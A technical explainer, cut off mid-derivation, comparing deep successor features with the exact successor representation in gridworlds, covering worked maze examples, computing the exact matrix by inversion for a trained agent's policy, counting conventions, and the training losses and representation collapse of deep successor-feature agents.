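# Comparing deep successor features with the exact successor representation in gridworlds

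## What successor representations and successor features predict

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The successor representation (SR) is a table that forecasts, for each situation the agent might be in, how often the agent will visit every situation from then on, with earlier visits counting for more than later ones. Successor features (SFs) are similar forecasts about properties of situations, such as whether food is in view, and they remain usable when there are too many situations to list.

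*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the SR and illustrated it on a navigation task. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) generalised it to features. In much of the later work, a neural network learns the successor features, often from images, and its outputs may not be the forecasts that their name implies. Researchers can check this in a gridworld, a small maze made of square cells, by computing the right answer exactly and comparing it with the network's outputs.

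### One agent in a small grid

Take a grid of six cells with an inner wall between A and B:

```
A | B   C
D   E   F
```

The agent's state is the cell it occupies. Its four actions are up, down, left and right. Because of the wall, the agent must go from A down to D, across to E and up again to reach B. Cell C holds a reward of 1, and the walk ends there.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy can be random, with all four actions equally likely in every cell, or it can fix one action per cell. This section uses two fixed policies. The upper route goes from A through D, E and B to C, and the lower route goes through F instead of B.

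Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the reward in C is worth 0.9^4 = 0.6561 to an agent starting in A, since both routes take four steps. A larger γ makes the forecast reach further ahead. The main published comparison between a network and an exact SR comes from the experiments in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024). Those experiments trained agents with γ = 0.99, at which a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 0.37 of its value.

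The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards along a walk. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. Under the upper route, A has a value of 0.6561, D has 0.729 and B has 0.9. To choose between actions, an agent needs the action value, which is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards.

### Counting visits

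The SR keeps the discounting and replaces rewards with visits. Its entry for a starting state s and a target state s′ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent will be in s′:

M^π(s, s′) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1{S_t = s′} | S_0 = s ]

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the term 1{S_t = s′} equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. For an agent starting in A, with γ = 0.9, the two routes give these rows:

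| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper route | 1 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Lower route | 1 | 0 | 0.6561 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The full SR has one such row for every starting cell. Under a random policy, the entries would be averages over all the walks the agent might take, and a cell it tends to revisit could have an entry well above 1.

Papers differ on whether the count includes the agent's current state. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) includes it, as the table above does. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, starts the count at the next state, which would give 0 for A and 1 for D on the upper route from A. Both conventions are valid, but anyone comparing numbers from two papers has to know which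 one each paper uses.

Values follow from visits by multiplication. If r(s′) is the reward in state s′, then

V^π(s) = Σ_{s′} M^π(s, s′) · r(s′)

The value is the discounted visits to each cell multiplied by the reward in that cell, summed over all cells. On the upper route only C has a reward, so the sum is 0.6561 × 1, which matches the value worked out above.

The SR helps when rewards change. Suppose the agent now receives a reward of −1 each time it enters cell B. The upper route from A is then worth 0.6561 − 0.729 = −0.0729, while the lower route is still worth 0.6561. The agent can calculate both values by multiplying the SR rows it already has by the new rewards, without further exploration or learning. For this reason, Carvalho and colleagues place the SR between two older families of methods. An agent with a full model of its surroundings can work out the consequences of almost any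 change but needs a lot of computation, whereas an agent that stores only values needs little computation to act but must relearn a great deal when rewards change. The SR takes about as little computation to use as stored values and adapts to new rewards almost as readily as a model. It adapts less easily to new walls, because blocking the passage between E and B, for example, would change entries throughout the table at once.

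Dayan was interested in what makes two states similar. A and B are next to each other in the grid, but an agent needs three moves to get from one to the other, and a good description of the grid should reflect this. Machado and colleagues illustrate the idea with a larger walled grid and a randomly moving agent. In the SR, a point the agent can reach quickly is closer than one that requires a long detour around the walls, regardless of straight-line distance.

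### From states to features

A table with a column for every state is infeasible for a robot with a camera and unwieldy even for a large maze. Barreto and colleagues therefore describe each state by a short list of numbers, the base features φ, which a designer can write by hand or a network can learn. The matrix Φ contains these features, with one row per state.

Suppose that two features describe the six cells. The first is 1 in the top row of the grid and 0 in the bottom row. The second is 1 in the goal cell C and 0 elsewhere. The successor features ψ are the expected discounted sums of these numbers along the agent's future path:

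ψ^π(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · φ(S_t) | S_0 = s ]

From A, the upper route passes through three cells of the top row (A, B and C), so the first successor feature is 1 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 2.3851. The lower route passes through only two top-row cells, A and C, which gives 1.6561. The second successor feature is 0.6561 on both routes. Each value is a sum of entries in the SR row for A, weighted by the features of the cells. Machado and colleagues write this for all states at once as M^πΦ.

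Carvalho and colleagues give a more everyday example, a kitchen robot whose features indicate whether an apple, milk, a fork or a knife is present. The successor features are high for apple and milk under the policy "open the fridge", and high for fork and knife under "open the drawer".

To get from features to reward, the method needs a third ingredient, the task vector w. It holds one weight per feature, and it has to satisfy r(s) = φ(s)·w, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding. When that holds, value has the same simple form:

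V^π(s) = ψ^π(s)·w

For the original task in the grid, w = (0, 1), so being in the top row is worth 0 and reaching the goal is worth 1. A new task in the same grid needs only a new w. Barreto and colleagues point out that the linear form loses no generality in principle, since a designer could always make the reward itself one of the features. In practice, the choice of features determines which other tasks the agent can switch to easily. The two features above could not express a penalty on cell B alone, because they are identical for A and B.

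The SR is the special case of successor features in which the base features are a one-hot code. This code gives every state its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all the others, so six cells need six features. The code loses no information. The discounted sum of a cell's feature is the discounted count of visits to that cell, so a state's successor features are exactly its row of the SR, and w is the list of rewards. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a one-hot code for an agent on a 10 × 10 grid with γ = 0.9, and notes that it lets the agent represent the true successor features without approximation. A learned code of a few hundred numbers is not guaranteed to allow this.

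The same definitions work for actions. A network used to choose actions usually outputs one set of successor features for each action, ψ(s, a), and the product of these features with w is the action value.

### How an agent learns the forecasts

An agent seldom knows in advance how its environment behaves, so it has to learn its forecasts from experience. The standard method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains a prediction towards the next observation plus the discounted next prediction. When the agent moves from D to E, for example, it adjusts its forecast for D towards one visit to D now plus 0.9 times the current forecast for E. It can do this before the walk finishes, and after enough steps the forecasts become consistent with one another.

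This update does not require a reward. Barreto and colleagues observe that the base features play the role that rewards play in ordinary value learning, so in principle any method that can learn values can also learn successor features.

A table is enough to store the SR of a small maze. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) uses a 12 × 12 grid with 84 free cells, so an SR over those cells has 7,056 entries, which a computer can easily store. The agents that Chua and colleagues trained, however, received a colour picture of 84 × 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers, at every step. A table would have to treat each distinct picture as a separate state, so what the agent learned about one picture would not help with a slightly different one. A neural network can apply what it has learned from one picture to similar ones.

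The network's output is also harder to learn than its short length suggests, because a state's successor features depend on every state that may come afterwards, while its base features depend on that state alone. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues show that a fixed linear formula can compute successor features from base features only when a single step of the agent's movement maps the base features onto combinations of themselves. For other features, the agent has to learn ψ, usually with a network and TD learning.

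### Why anyone checks

An agent can collect plenty of reward even if its successor features are wrong, because it needs only the product ψ·w to choose a good action, and many different vectors ψ give the same product. In the six-cell grid, with w = (0, 1), the correct successor features of A on the upper route are (2.3851, 0.6561). A network that produced (40, 0.6561) would compute the same value and could act just as well, but its first number would be useless as a forecast of time in the top row.

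The error would go unnoticed until somebody relied on that number. Suppose the task changes so that each visit to the top row gives a reward of −1, making w = (−1, 1). The true value of the upper route is then about −1.73 and that of the lower route is −1, but the faulty network would estimate about −39.3 for the upper route. Even before the task changed, the error would mislead an engineer who inspected the network to find out where the agent was heading, or a neuroscientist who used the network as a model of the brain. The SR has already been linked to the brain, and Côté-Gauthier and colleagues cite the proposal that place cells, neurons in the hippocampus, encode it.

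This worry applies directly to the method of Chua and colleagues, because they train ψ through its product with w and never compare it with a count of visits. They give a mathematical argument that this training should still produce true successor features, and comparing ψ with the exact SR would test whether it does. The older method, which applies TD learning to the features themselves, can also fail through representation collapse, in which the network gives nearly the same features to every state.

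Such a measurement needs a known answer, which gridworlds provide. The states of a grid can be listed, and its designer knows what each action does in each state. Once the policy is fixed, the probability of moving from any state to any other is also known, and a single matrix calculation gives the exact SR without any learning. The test is not trivial, because the network receives only the pictures. Chua and colleagues chose their maze environments partly because the transitions are "easy to quantify". They also trained agents to control simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where positions and speeds vary continuously and the states cannot be listed, but they ran their correlation analysis against the exact SR in the grids.

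A successor representation is defined for a single policy, but a learning agent's policy keeps changing, so anyone computing the exact matrix must choose which policy to use and from which point in training.

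## Computing the exact matrix for a particular agent

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one moment of training. To compute the exact matrix for a checkpoint's policy, a researcher lists the states and the moves between them, reads the action probabilities from the network, and then inverts a matrix.

### Listing the states and what each action does

Chua and colleagues built their grids with MiniGrid, a software package for small grid environments. A MiniGrid agent faces one of four directions and can only move forward. *BabyAI* (2018) lists seven actions for the package, including picking up objects and opening doors, but an agent that only walks to a goal needs three: turn left, turn right and move forward.

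A state in such a grid is a cell together with a heading. An agent next to the goal and facing it can reach it in one step, whereas an agent in the same cell facing the other way needs two turns and a step. In the 84-cell maze of Côté-Gauthier and colleagues, an agent with a heading would have 84 × 4 = 336 states. Adding up the four columns for each cell in the finished matrix gives the visits per cell. Dropping the heading before computing the matrix would give wrong numbers, because the cell alone does not determine where the agent can go next.

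A state has to include everything that affects what happens next. In the MiniGrid program printed in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a state consists of the contents of the grid, the agent's position and heading, and whatever it is carrying. In a maze without doors or movable objects, only the position and heading change, so the researcher can ignore the rest.

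The next step is to fill in a table P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The same program numbers the headings from 0 to 3. A left turn subtracts 1 and a right turn adds 1, modulo 4. Moving forward changes the agent's position if the cell ahead is free and otherwise has no effect. Each state-action pair therefore has a single successor, with probability 1. The program treats lava as a wall that blocks the agent, so anyone who reuses it should check it against the environment in which the agent trained.

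In some grids, moves have random outcomes. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) uses a 3 × 4 grid in which the agent moves in its intended direction with probability p and slips to either side with probability (1 − p)/2. If a move would take the agent off the grid, it stays where it is. With p = 0.8, an agent in the bottom-left corner that tries to go up succeeds with probability 0.8, slips right with probability 0.1, and stays put with probability 0.1 because there is no cell to its left. If it tries to go left, it stays put with probability 0.9 and goes up with probability 0.1. This randomness puts more non-zero numbers in the table but does not change the rest of the procedure.

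### Reading the policy from the network

The network takes an observation as input rather than a cell and a heading, so the researcher has to place the agent in each state, produce the observation and run the network on it. The observation must be of the same kind as in training. According to *BabyAI*, a MiniGrid agent by default receives a coded description of the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it, and the full colour picture is for human viewers. Chua and colleagues instead trained their agents on colour pictures, some showing the whole grid and some only part of it.

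With a partial view, two different states can look identical, so a network without memory outputs the same action probabilities and the same forecast for both. The states still need separate rows in the matrix, since the agent may end up in different places from each. If the network has memory, or receives several past frames at once, its action probabilities can depend on how the agent reached its current state, and a table of current states is no longer enough. Chua and colleagues gave their grid agents one frame at a time, which avoids this complication.

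Some networks output action probabilities directly. The network of Chua and colleagues outputs successor features for each action, and the researcher has to work out the policy from them:

1. Run the network on the picture and the task vector w to get ψ(s, a) for each of the three actions.
2. Multiply each ψ(s, a) by w to get three action values.
3. Apply the agent's rule for choosing actions, which here is ε-greedy.

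Under an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, the agent takes a random action one time in ten, and that action is sometimes the best one. With three actions, the best action therefore has probability 0.9 + 0.1/3 ≈ 0.933, and each of the others has probability of about 0.033. If two actions have the same value, the researcher should break the tie the way the agent's code does. The task vector must come from the same checkpoint because it is both an input to the network and a multiplier of the network's output.

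The policy and the table of moves combine into the transition matrix:

P^π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a|s) · P(s′|s, a)

For an agent in open space whose best action is to move forward, the row for its current state has 0.933 in the column for the cell ahead with the same heading, and 0.033 in each of the two columns for the current cell with a new heading. If there is a wall ahead, the 0.933 goes in the column for the current state. Every row should sum to 1, except possibly the rows for the goal.

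### Why an inverse matrix counts visits

The matrix P^π (P for short) gives probabilities for one step. Multiplying it by itself gives probabilities for two steps, because the multiplication adds up all the possible states in between. In general, as *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) explains, P^k contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in exactly k steps. The expected discounted number of visits is the sum of these probabilities over all k, each multiplied by its discount:

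M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

The identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, counts the agent's visit to its starting state at step 0. *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (2018) identifies the sum I + γP + (γP)² + … as the Neumann series of γP, the matrix version of the geometric series 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x).

The proof also follows the one for ordinary numbers. Stop the sum after the term γⁿPⁿ and multiply it by (I − γP). Nearly everything cancels, leaving

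I − γⁿ⁺¹Pⁿ⁺¹

The product (I − γP)(I + γP + … + γⁿPⁿ) equals I − γⁿ⁺¹Pⁿ⁺¹. The entries of Pⁿ⁺¹ are probabilities, so they never exceed 1. Since γ is below 1, γⁿ⁺¹ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the product approaches I. Therefore (I − γP)M = I, so M is the inverse of I − γP.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves that I − γP is invertible by showing that only the zero vector satisfies (I − γP)x = 0, or equivalently x = γPx. Each entry of Px is an average of entries of x, so no entry of Px can exceed the largest entry of x in absolute value. Multiplying by γ < 1 makes the entries smaller, so x can equal γPx only if all its entries are zero. The argument fails at γ = 1, where an agent that wanders forever visits some states infinitely often and the sum has no finite value.

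Separating the first term of the sum from the rest gives M = I + γPM. Temporal-difference learning uses experience to gradually approach an M that satisfies this equation. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that when P is known, M can be computed directly as the inverse (I − γP)⁻¹.

### A corridor with three cells

A corridor with a left, a middle and a right cell is small enough to work through by hand. To keep it simple, the agent has no heading and chooses between two actions, left and right, with equal probability. If it bumps into an end wall, it stays where it is. The transition matrix is

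```
            left   middle   right
left        0.5     0.5      0
middle      0.5     0        0.5
right       0       0.5      0.5
```

Let γ = 0.5. The first column of M holds the expected discounted visits to the left cell from each of the three starting cells. If these are x, y and z, the relation M = I + γPM gives

x = 1 + 0.25x + 0.25y
y = 0.25x + 0.25z
z = 0.25y + 0.25z

The 1 appears only in the first equation because only an agent that starts in the left cell has visited it at step 0. The third equation gives z = y/3. Putting that into the second gives y = 3x/11, and the first then gives x ≈ 1.467, so y = 0.4 and z ≈ 0.133. Repeating the calculation for the other two columns completes the matrix:

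| Start | Left | Middle | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.467 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 2 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Right | 0.133 | 0.4 | 1.467 | 2 |

If episodes never end, the agent is in exactly one cell at every step, so the discounted visits in each row must add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here and 100 when γ = 0.99. A different sum points to an error in P or in the calculation.

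The check does not catch every mistake. Suppose somebody computes one matrix for an agent that always goes left and another for an agent that always goes right, then averages the two. Starting from the left cell, the first agent never leaves it and has the row (2, 0, 0), while the second has (1, 0.5, 0.5). Their average, (1.5, 0.25, 0.25), also sums to 2 but is not the row for the random agent, which makes a new choice at every step and often turns back. The correct method averages over actions in P, before the inversion. A researcher can catch errors like this by simulating the agent many times from a few starting states and comparing the discounted visits with the matrix.

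### Conventions that change the numbers

Starting the count at the next state instead of the current one gives PM, which equals (M − I)/γ when γ > 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, uses this form, as do Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*. Multiplying M by (1 − γ) instead makes each row sum to 1. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) interprets the resulting entries as probabilities. If a walk stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, each entry is the probability that a walk from the row's state stops in the column's state.

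The middle row of the corridor shows how much these choices matter:

| Convention | Formula | Left | Middle | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the present state | M | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| From the next state | (M − I)/γ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Normalised, from the present state | (1 − γ)M | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

Normalising shrinks every entry by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Starting the count at the next state reverses the order here, because an agent in the middle cell always leaves it on its first move. The rows of both unnormalised versions sum to 2, so row sums cannot be used to tell which version a program has produced. A diagonal entry below 1 rules out M, because M includes the agent's visit to its current state.

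Whether the sum starts with the present state or the next one matters when comparing the exact matrix with a network. Chua and colleagues define successor features as a sum that starts with the features of the next state, but their formula for the exact matrix, (I − γT)^−1, where T is the transition matrix, starts with the present state. At their discount of 0.99, switching the matrix to the next-state convention raises the off-diagonal entries by about 1 per cent and lowers the diagonal entries by roughly one visit.

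Their network also has a separate output for each action, while M has one row per state. One solution is to treat each state-action pair as a state. Both Côté-Gauthier and colleagues and *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* do this, using a transition matrix whose entries are P(s′|s, a) · π(a′|s′), the probability that the agent reaches s′ and then chooses a′. With three actions, the 336 states in the earlier example become 1,008 pairs.

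If the researcher needs only the visits to states, the smaller matrix is enough. For a count that starts at the next state, the row for action a in state s is

Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) · M(s′, ·)

In the corridor, an agent that goes right from the left cell arrives in the middle, so its row is the middle row of M, (0.4, 1.2, 0.4). An agent that goes left hits the wall and stays in the left cell, which gives (1.467, 0.4, 0.133). The average of the two is (0.933, 0.8, 0.267), the left row of PM. It would be wrong to compare the network's output for "right" with this average, because the average is the correct forecast for an agent that has not yet chosen its action.

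### Goals and time limits

The random agent in the corridor had no goal. Now suppose that the right cell is a goal and that the agent always goes right, again with γ = 0.5. Starting from the left cell, it reaches the goal after two steps, with a discount of 0.25. What happens next depends on how the researcher fills in the goal's row of P:

- If arrival ends the episode, the row contains only zeros. The agent's visits are (1, 0.5, 0.25), which sum to 1.75.
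- If the goal absorbs the agent, the row has a 1 on the diagonal, and the agent keeps visiting the goal forever. Its visits are (1, 0.5, 0.5), which sum to 2.

The last entry doubles because 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5. In general, absorption divides every entry in the goal's column by 1 − γ and leaves the other columns unchanged. At γ = 0.99 it makes the goal's column 100 times larger, so that column can dominate any comparison that uses raw entries.

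The right choice depends on how the agent was trained. The usual temporal-difference target includes the network's own next prediction, a practice called bootstrapping. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the usual rule that the target contains only the final reward when an episode genuinely ends. The corresponding target for successor features contains only the features of the final state. A network trained this way should be compared with a matrix in which the goal's row is zero. The row sums then fall below 1/(1 − γ), so that value becomes an upper limit in the earlier check.

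A different error can occur when someone estimates P from a log of the agent's steps. The entry after the goal is the start of the next episode, so a program that ignores episode boundaries will record a transition from the goal to the start. In the corridor, with every episode starting in the left cell, this would change the last entry from 0.25 to about 0.286 and bring the row sum back to 2, so the result would pass the usual check.

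Many environments also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* calls it a common mistake to treat these time-outs as true endings when the task has no time limit, and recommends that the agent continue to bootstrap at them. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the same rule and describes it as standard practice for off-policy methods, which can learn from another policy's experience. If the agent was trained this way, the researcher can leave the time limit out of P.

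If training did treat time-outs as endings, the correct forecast would depend on how many steps remained, so an exact matrix would need a separate copy of each state for every possible number of remaining steps. The effect is small at the start of an episode if the limit is much longer than the discount horizon. Chua and colleagues and Côté-Gauthier and colleagues both stop episodes after 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, visits after step 400 would make up about 1.8 per cent of the discounted total in an endless walk. With a limit of 100 steps, the share would be about 37 per cent. The effect is larger near the end of an episode, where almost all of the agent's discounted future visits would fall after the limit.

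### Discount, precision and cost

The matrix must use the same discount the agent trained with. For the random agent in the corridor, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the left row from (1.467, 0.4, 0.133) to about (4.357, 3.103, 2.539). Rescaling cannot correct for this difference, because the right cell's share of the normalised row is 0.067 at γ = 0.5 and 0.254 at γ = 0.9.

A discount close to 1 also makes the calculation more sensitive to small errors. The usual measure of this is the condition number, which limits how much a small relative error in the input can grow in the output. To find it, measure the size of a matrix by its largest row sum, ignoring minus signs. The size of I − γP is at most 1 + γ, and the size of its inverse is at most 1/(1 − γ). The condition number is the product of the two sizes, so it cannot exceed

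(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

The limit is 3 at γ = 0.5, and the random corridor reaches it exactly. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 199. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, and a factor of 199 makes two or three of them unreliable, so rounding is not a concern for a gridworld.

Errors in the policy are more serious. If the probabilities in each row of P are off by a total of 0.001, the matrix can change by up to γ/(1 − γ) × 0.001 of its size, or about 10 per cent at γ = 0.99. It is therefore better to read the action probabilities from the network than to estimate them by watching the agent.

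For a small maze, the calculation takes a fraction of a second. A matrix for 336 states has 112,896 entries, and any numerical library can solve (I − γP)M = I directly. But doubling the sides of a square grid gives four times as many states, 16 times as many entries and about 64 times as much work for a standard solver. An open grid of 100 × 100 cells with four headings has 40,000 states, and its full matrix would take up 12.8 gigabytes. Movable objects also add states, because each state must specify the position of every object that can move. A single movable box would multiply the 336 states by about 80.

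The researcher often does not need the whole matrix M. To compute the exact successor features for given base features Φ, the researcher only has to solve (I − γP)Ψ = Φ, where Ψ has one column per feature instead of one per state. The network of Chua and colleagues has 256 features, so in the 100 × 100 grid Ψ would have about 10 million entries, compared with 1.6 billion for M. P takes very little memory, because without random slips each of its rows in a three-action grid has at most three non-zero entries. Instead of solving the equation directly, the researcher can start from a guess for Ψ and repeatedly replace it with Φ + γPΨ. Each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 1,375 repetitions reduce it by a factor of a million.

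*Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) shows that the same inverse appears in PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. The probability that a surfer follows a link instead of jumping back to a starting page corresponds to γ. For systems too large to invert, Millidge suggests learning the matrix with updates like those in temporal-difference learning. This can be useful to an agent, but a researcher testing a network this way would be comparing one learned estimate with another.

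## How deep successor-feature agents are trained, and what the training guarantees

The matrix calculation gives exact forecasts because it starts from the true table of moves. A network, which doesn't have this table, starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from a target. Training corrects an error in ψ only if the error raises the loss, so how far a researcher can trust ψ depends on the loss used.

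### From a picture to an action

Chua and colleagues' network passes each picture through an encoder with four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. The encoder's output, h, feeds two branches. One divides h by its length to get the base features φ, a unit vector with 256 entries. The other combines h with the task vector w and passes the result through further layers, which output 256 successor features for each of the three actions.

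The agent multiplies each action's successor features by w and picks an action by the ε-greedy rule. The base features don't directly affect this choice, but during training the network uses φ(S′)·w to predict the reward for arriving in the next state, S′. The successor features need w as an input because they forecast where the agent will go, and the best route depends on the rewards.

### The standard loss and how it permits collapse

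The older way to train such a network applies TD learning to each successor feature separately. If the agent takes action A in state S, arrives in S′ and would next take action a′, the SF-TD loss is

L_SF = ½ ‖φ(S′) + γψ(S′, a′, w) − ψ(S, A, w)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of the vector between them. The loss is zero when each successor feature equals the value of its base feature at the next step plus the discounted value of the successor feature at that step.

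This is a sound way to learn when φ is fixed and differs between states. Only the true forecasts satisfy the equation everywhere, because I − γP is invertible. Learning φ as well causes a problem, because the network can then reduce the loss by making φ easier to forecast.

Chua and colleagues prove that this can go all the way to collapse. Suppose φ equals a constant vector c₁ in every state and ψ equals a constant vector c₂ for every state and action. The loss becomes

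½ ‖c₁ + γc₂ − c₂‖² = ½ ‖c₁ − (1 − γ)c₂‖²

which is zero whenever c₁ = (1 − γ)c₂. With γ = 0.9, for example, a network could output φ = (0.6, 0.8) and ψ = (6, 8) for every picture. These base features have length 1, so normalising them does not prevent the collapse. The forecast is even correct, since an agent that sees 0.6 at every step forever collects 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. It is useless all the same, because it is identical in every state.

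The proof leaves out the end of an episode, where the target contains only φ and the constants above would produce an error. But φ can still be constant at zero loss if ψ shrinks as the end approaches, in which case ψ predicts only how much longer the episode will last.

Evidence suggests that the SF-TD loss not only permits collapse but causes it. Chua and colleagues trained an agent with this loss in a two-room grid and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of its successor features, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average similarity approached 1, and the agent performed poorly. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) had already warned that the loss cannot work alone on raw pixels, because a network can satisfy it by outputting zero everywhere. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar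 risk for any method that trains features together with a target built from them.

### Earlier remedies and what they cost

Most remedies also train φ on a task that constant features could not support. In *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) trained φ to predict the reward and to let a second network, the decoder, reconstruct the input image. The decoder could not reconstruct different images from identical features. Training alternates between updating the encoder, the decoder and w, and updating the successor branch with everything else fixed, so the SF-TD loss never changes φ. In a grid maze, the agent did as well as a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns action values directly. Even so, Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that learning features that discriminate between states was one of the method's major remaining problems.

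The later papers *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* and *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* predict the next image instead of the current one, which favours the parts of the image that the agent can influence. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) still reconstructs the input, but also scales φ to length 1 and freezes it after a set number of steps.

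Reconstruction requires training a decoder, and it rewards accuracy on all pixels, whether or not they matter to the task. Chua and colleagues found that reconstruction produced poor features from images of the whole grid, which they attribute to the agent's moves changing very few pixels.

An orthogonality loss penalises similar features directly. It pulls the features of consecutive states together and pushes those of randomly paired states towards right angles. For features of length 1 it amounts, apart from a constant, to

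E‖φ(S) − φ(S′)‖² + λ · E(φ(x)·φ(y))²

where x and y are states drawn at random from past experience and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If every state had the same features, the first term would be zero but the second would be at its maximum. The cost is the extra computation over pairs of states, and often a slow start. In the experiments of Chua and colleagues, agents with this loss had early difficulty finding a good policy, although in one fully visible grid such an agent finished slightly ahead of their own.

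The largest comparison of ways to obtain φ, *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022), favours this family. It tested ten of them on 13 tasks in four simulated environments, scoring each as a percentage of what an ordinary agent achieved when trained on the same data with the rewards included. Features trained with an orthogonality term of this kind averaged 74 per cent and were the only successor-feature variant to do well consistently.

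A simpler option is to take φ from a random network and never train it. This makes collapse impossible, but the features may not suit the rewards. Touati and colleagues found that random features did surprisingly well with a simulated four-legged robot but not across all their environments. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues also fix the features, but use eigenvectors of the transition matrix. One step of movement only rescales these eigenvectors, so their linear formula gives ψ directly and the agent has to learn only w. This method requires computing the eigenvectors first.

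The remaining option is to train φ in a separate phase before the agent sees any rewards. If the environment changes, that phase may have to be repeated. Chua and colleagues tested a pretrained agent in a 3D maze with slippery floors, and its performance declined after the first task even when the floors were least slippery. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) calls the need to specify φ in advance the central limitation of successor features.

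Features can also distinguish every state and still be unable to express the reward. In the maze that Touati and colleagues used, the agent's x and y coordinates already describe its position completely, and encoder-based methods could add little. But a weighted sum of x and y can only reward moving in some direction, not reaching a single point, and none of these methods learned good policies in the maze.

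### The Simple SF method

Chua and colleagues drop the SF-TD loss and use two others, in a method they call Simple SF:

L_w = ½ (R − φ(S′)·w)²

L_ψ = ½ (ŷ − ψ(S, A, w)·w)²

ŷ = R + γ max_a′ ψ̄(S′, a′, w)·w

R is the reward for the step. The bar over ψ marks a slower-changing copy of the network, commonly used to keep the target steady. The maximum makes the target use the greedy next action, although the agent acts ε-greedily.

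The first loss measures how well φ and w predict the reward, and it trains only w. A stop-gradient treats φ as a constant when computing the update, so this loss doesn't change the encoder. Without the stop-gradient, the encoder could help reduce the loss by making φ less informative. In a maze with a single goal, nearly every reward is zero, so features close to zero would predict almost all of them correctly. Normalising φ prevents that particular shortcut, but removing the stop-gradient still made learning worse in the 3D maze.

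The second loss is the standard action-value loss, with each value written as ψ·w. It trains the successor branch and the encoder, so it also changes φ, which comes from the same encoder. Neither loss measures whether each feature of ψ equals the discounted sum of the corresponding feature of φ.

This removes the incentive to collapse. The value q cannot be the same for every state and action, because a step without reward requires q = γq, and so q = 0, while the step into the goal requires q = 1. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the same effect for networks that predict their own next internal state. Training a network only on this prediction can have vacuous solutions, and training it on the main task at the same time prevents them.

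Training a representation to predict values preserves only the distinctions between states that those values require. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which two states have equal action values under a random policy but lead to different sequences of rewards. A representation trained only to predict those values can merge the two states. If it does, an agent that relies on it cannot find the best policy.

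In the grids, Simple SF agents generally collected at least as much reward as the alternatives, and in the slippery 3D maze they also trained faster. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) builds on the same two losses for environments that change gradually.

### What Proposition 1 proves

Chua and colleagues use Proposition 1 to argue that this training still produces true successor features. The proposition compares the gradients of the old and new losses. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change in ψ would raise the loss fastest, and training moves in the opposite direction.

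Write δ for the error inside the SF-TD loss:

δ = φ(S′) + γψ̄(S′, a′, w) − ψ(S, A, w)

This is a vector with one entry per feature. The gradient of the SF-TD loss with respect to ψ(S, A, w) is −δ, so training corrects every entry. The gradient of the value loss is

−(R + γψ̄(S′, a′, w)·w − ψ(S, A, w)·w) w

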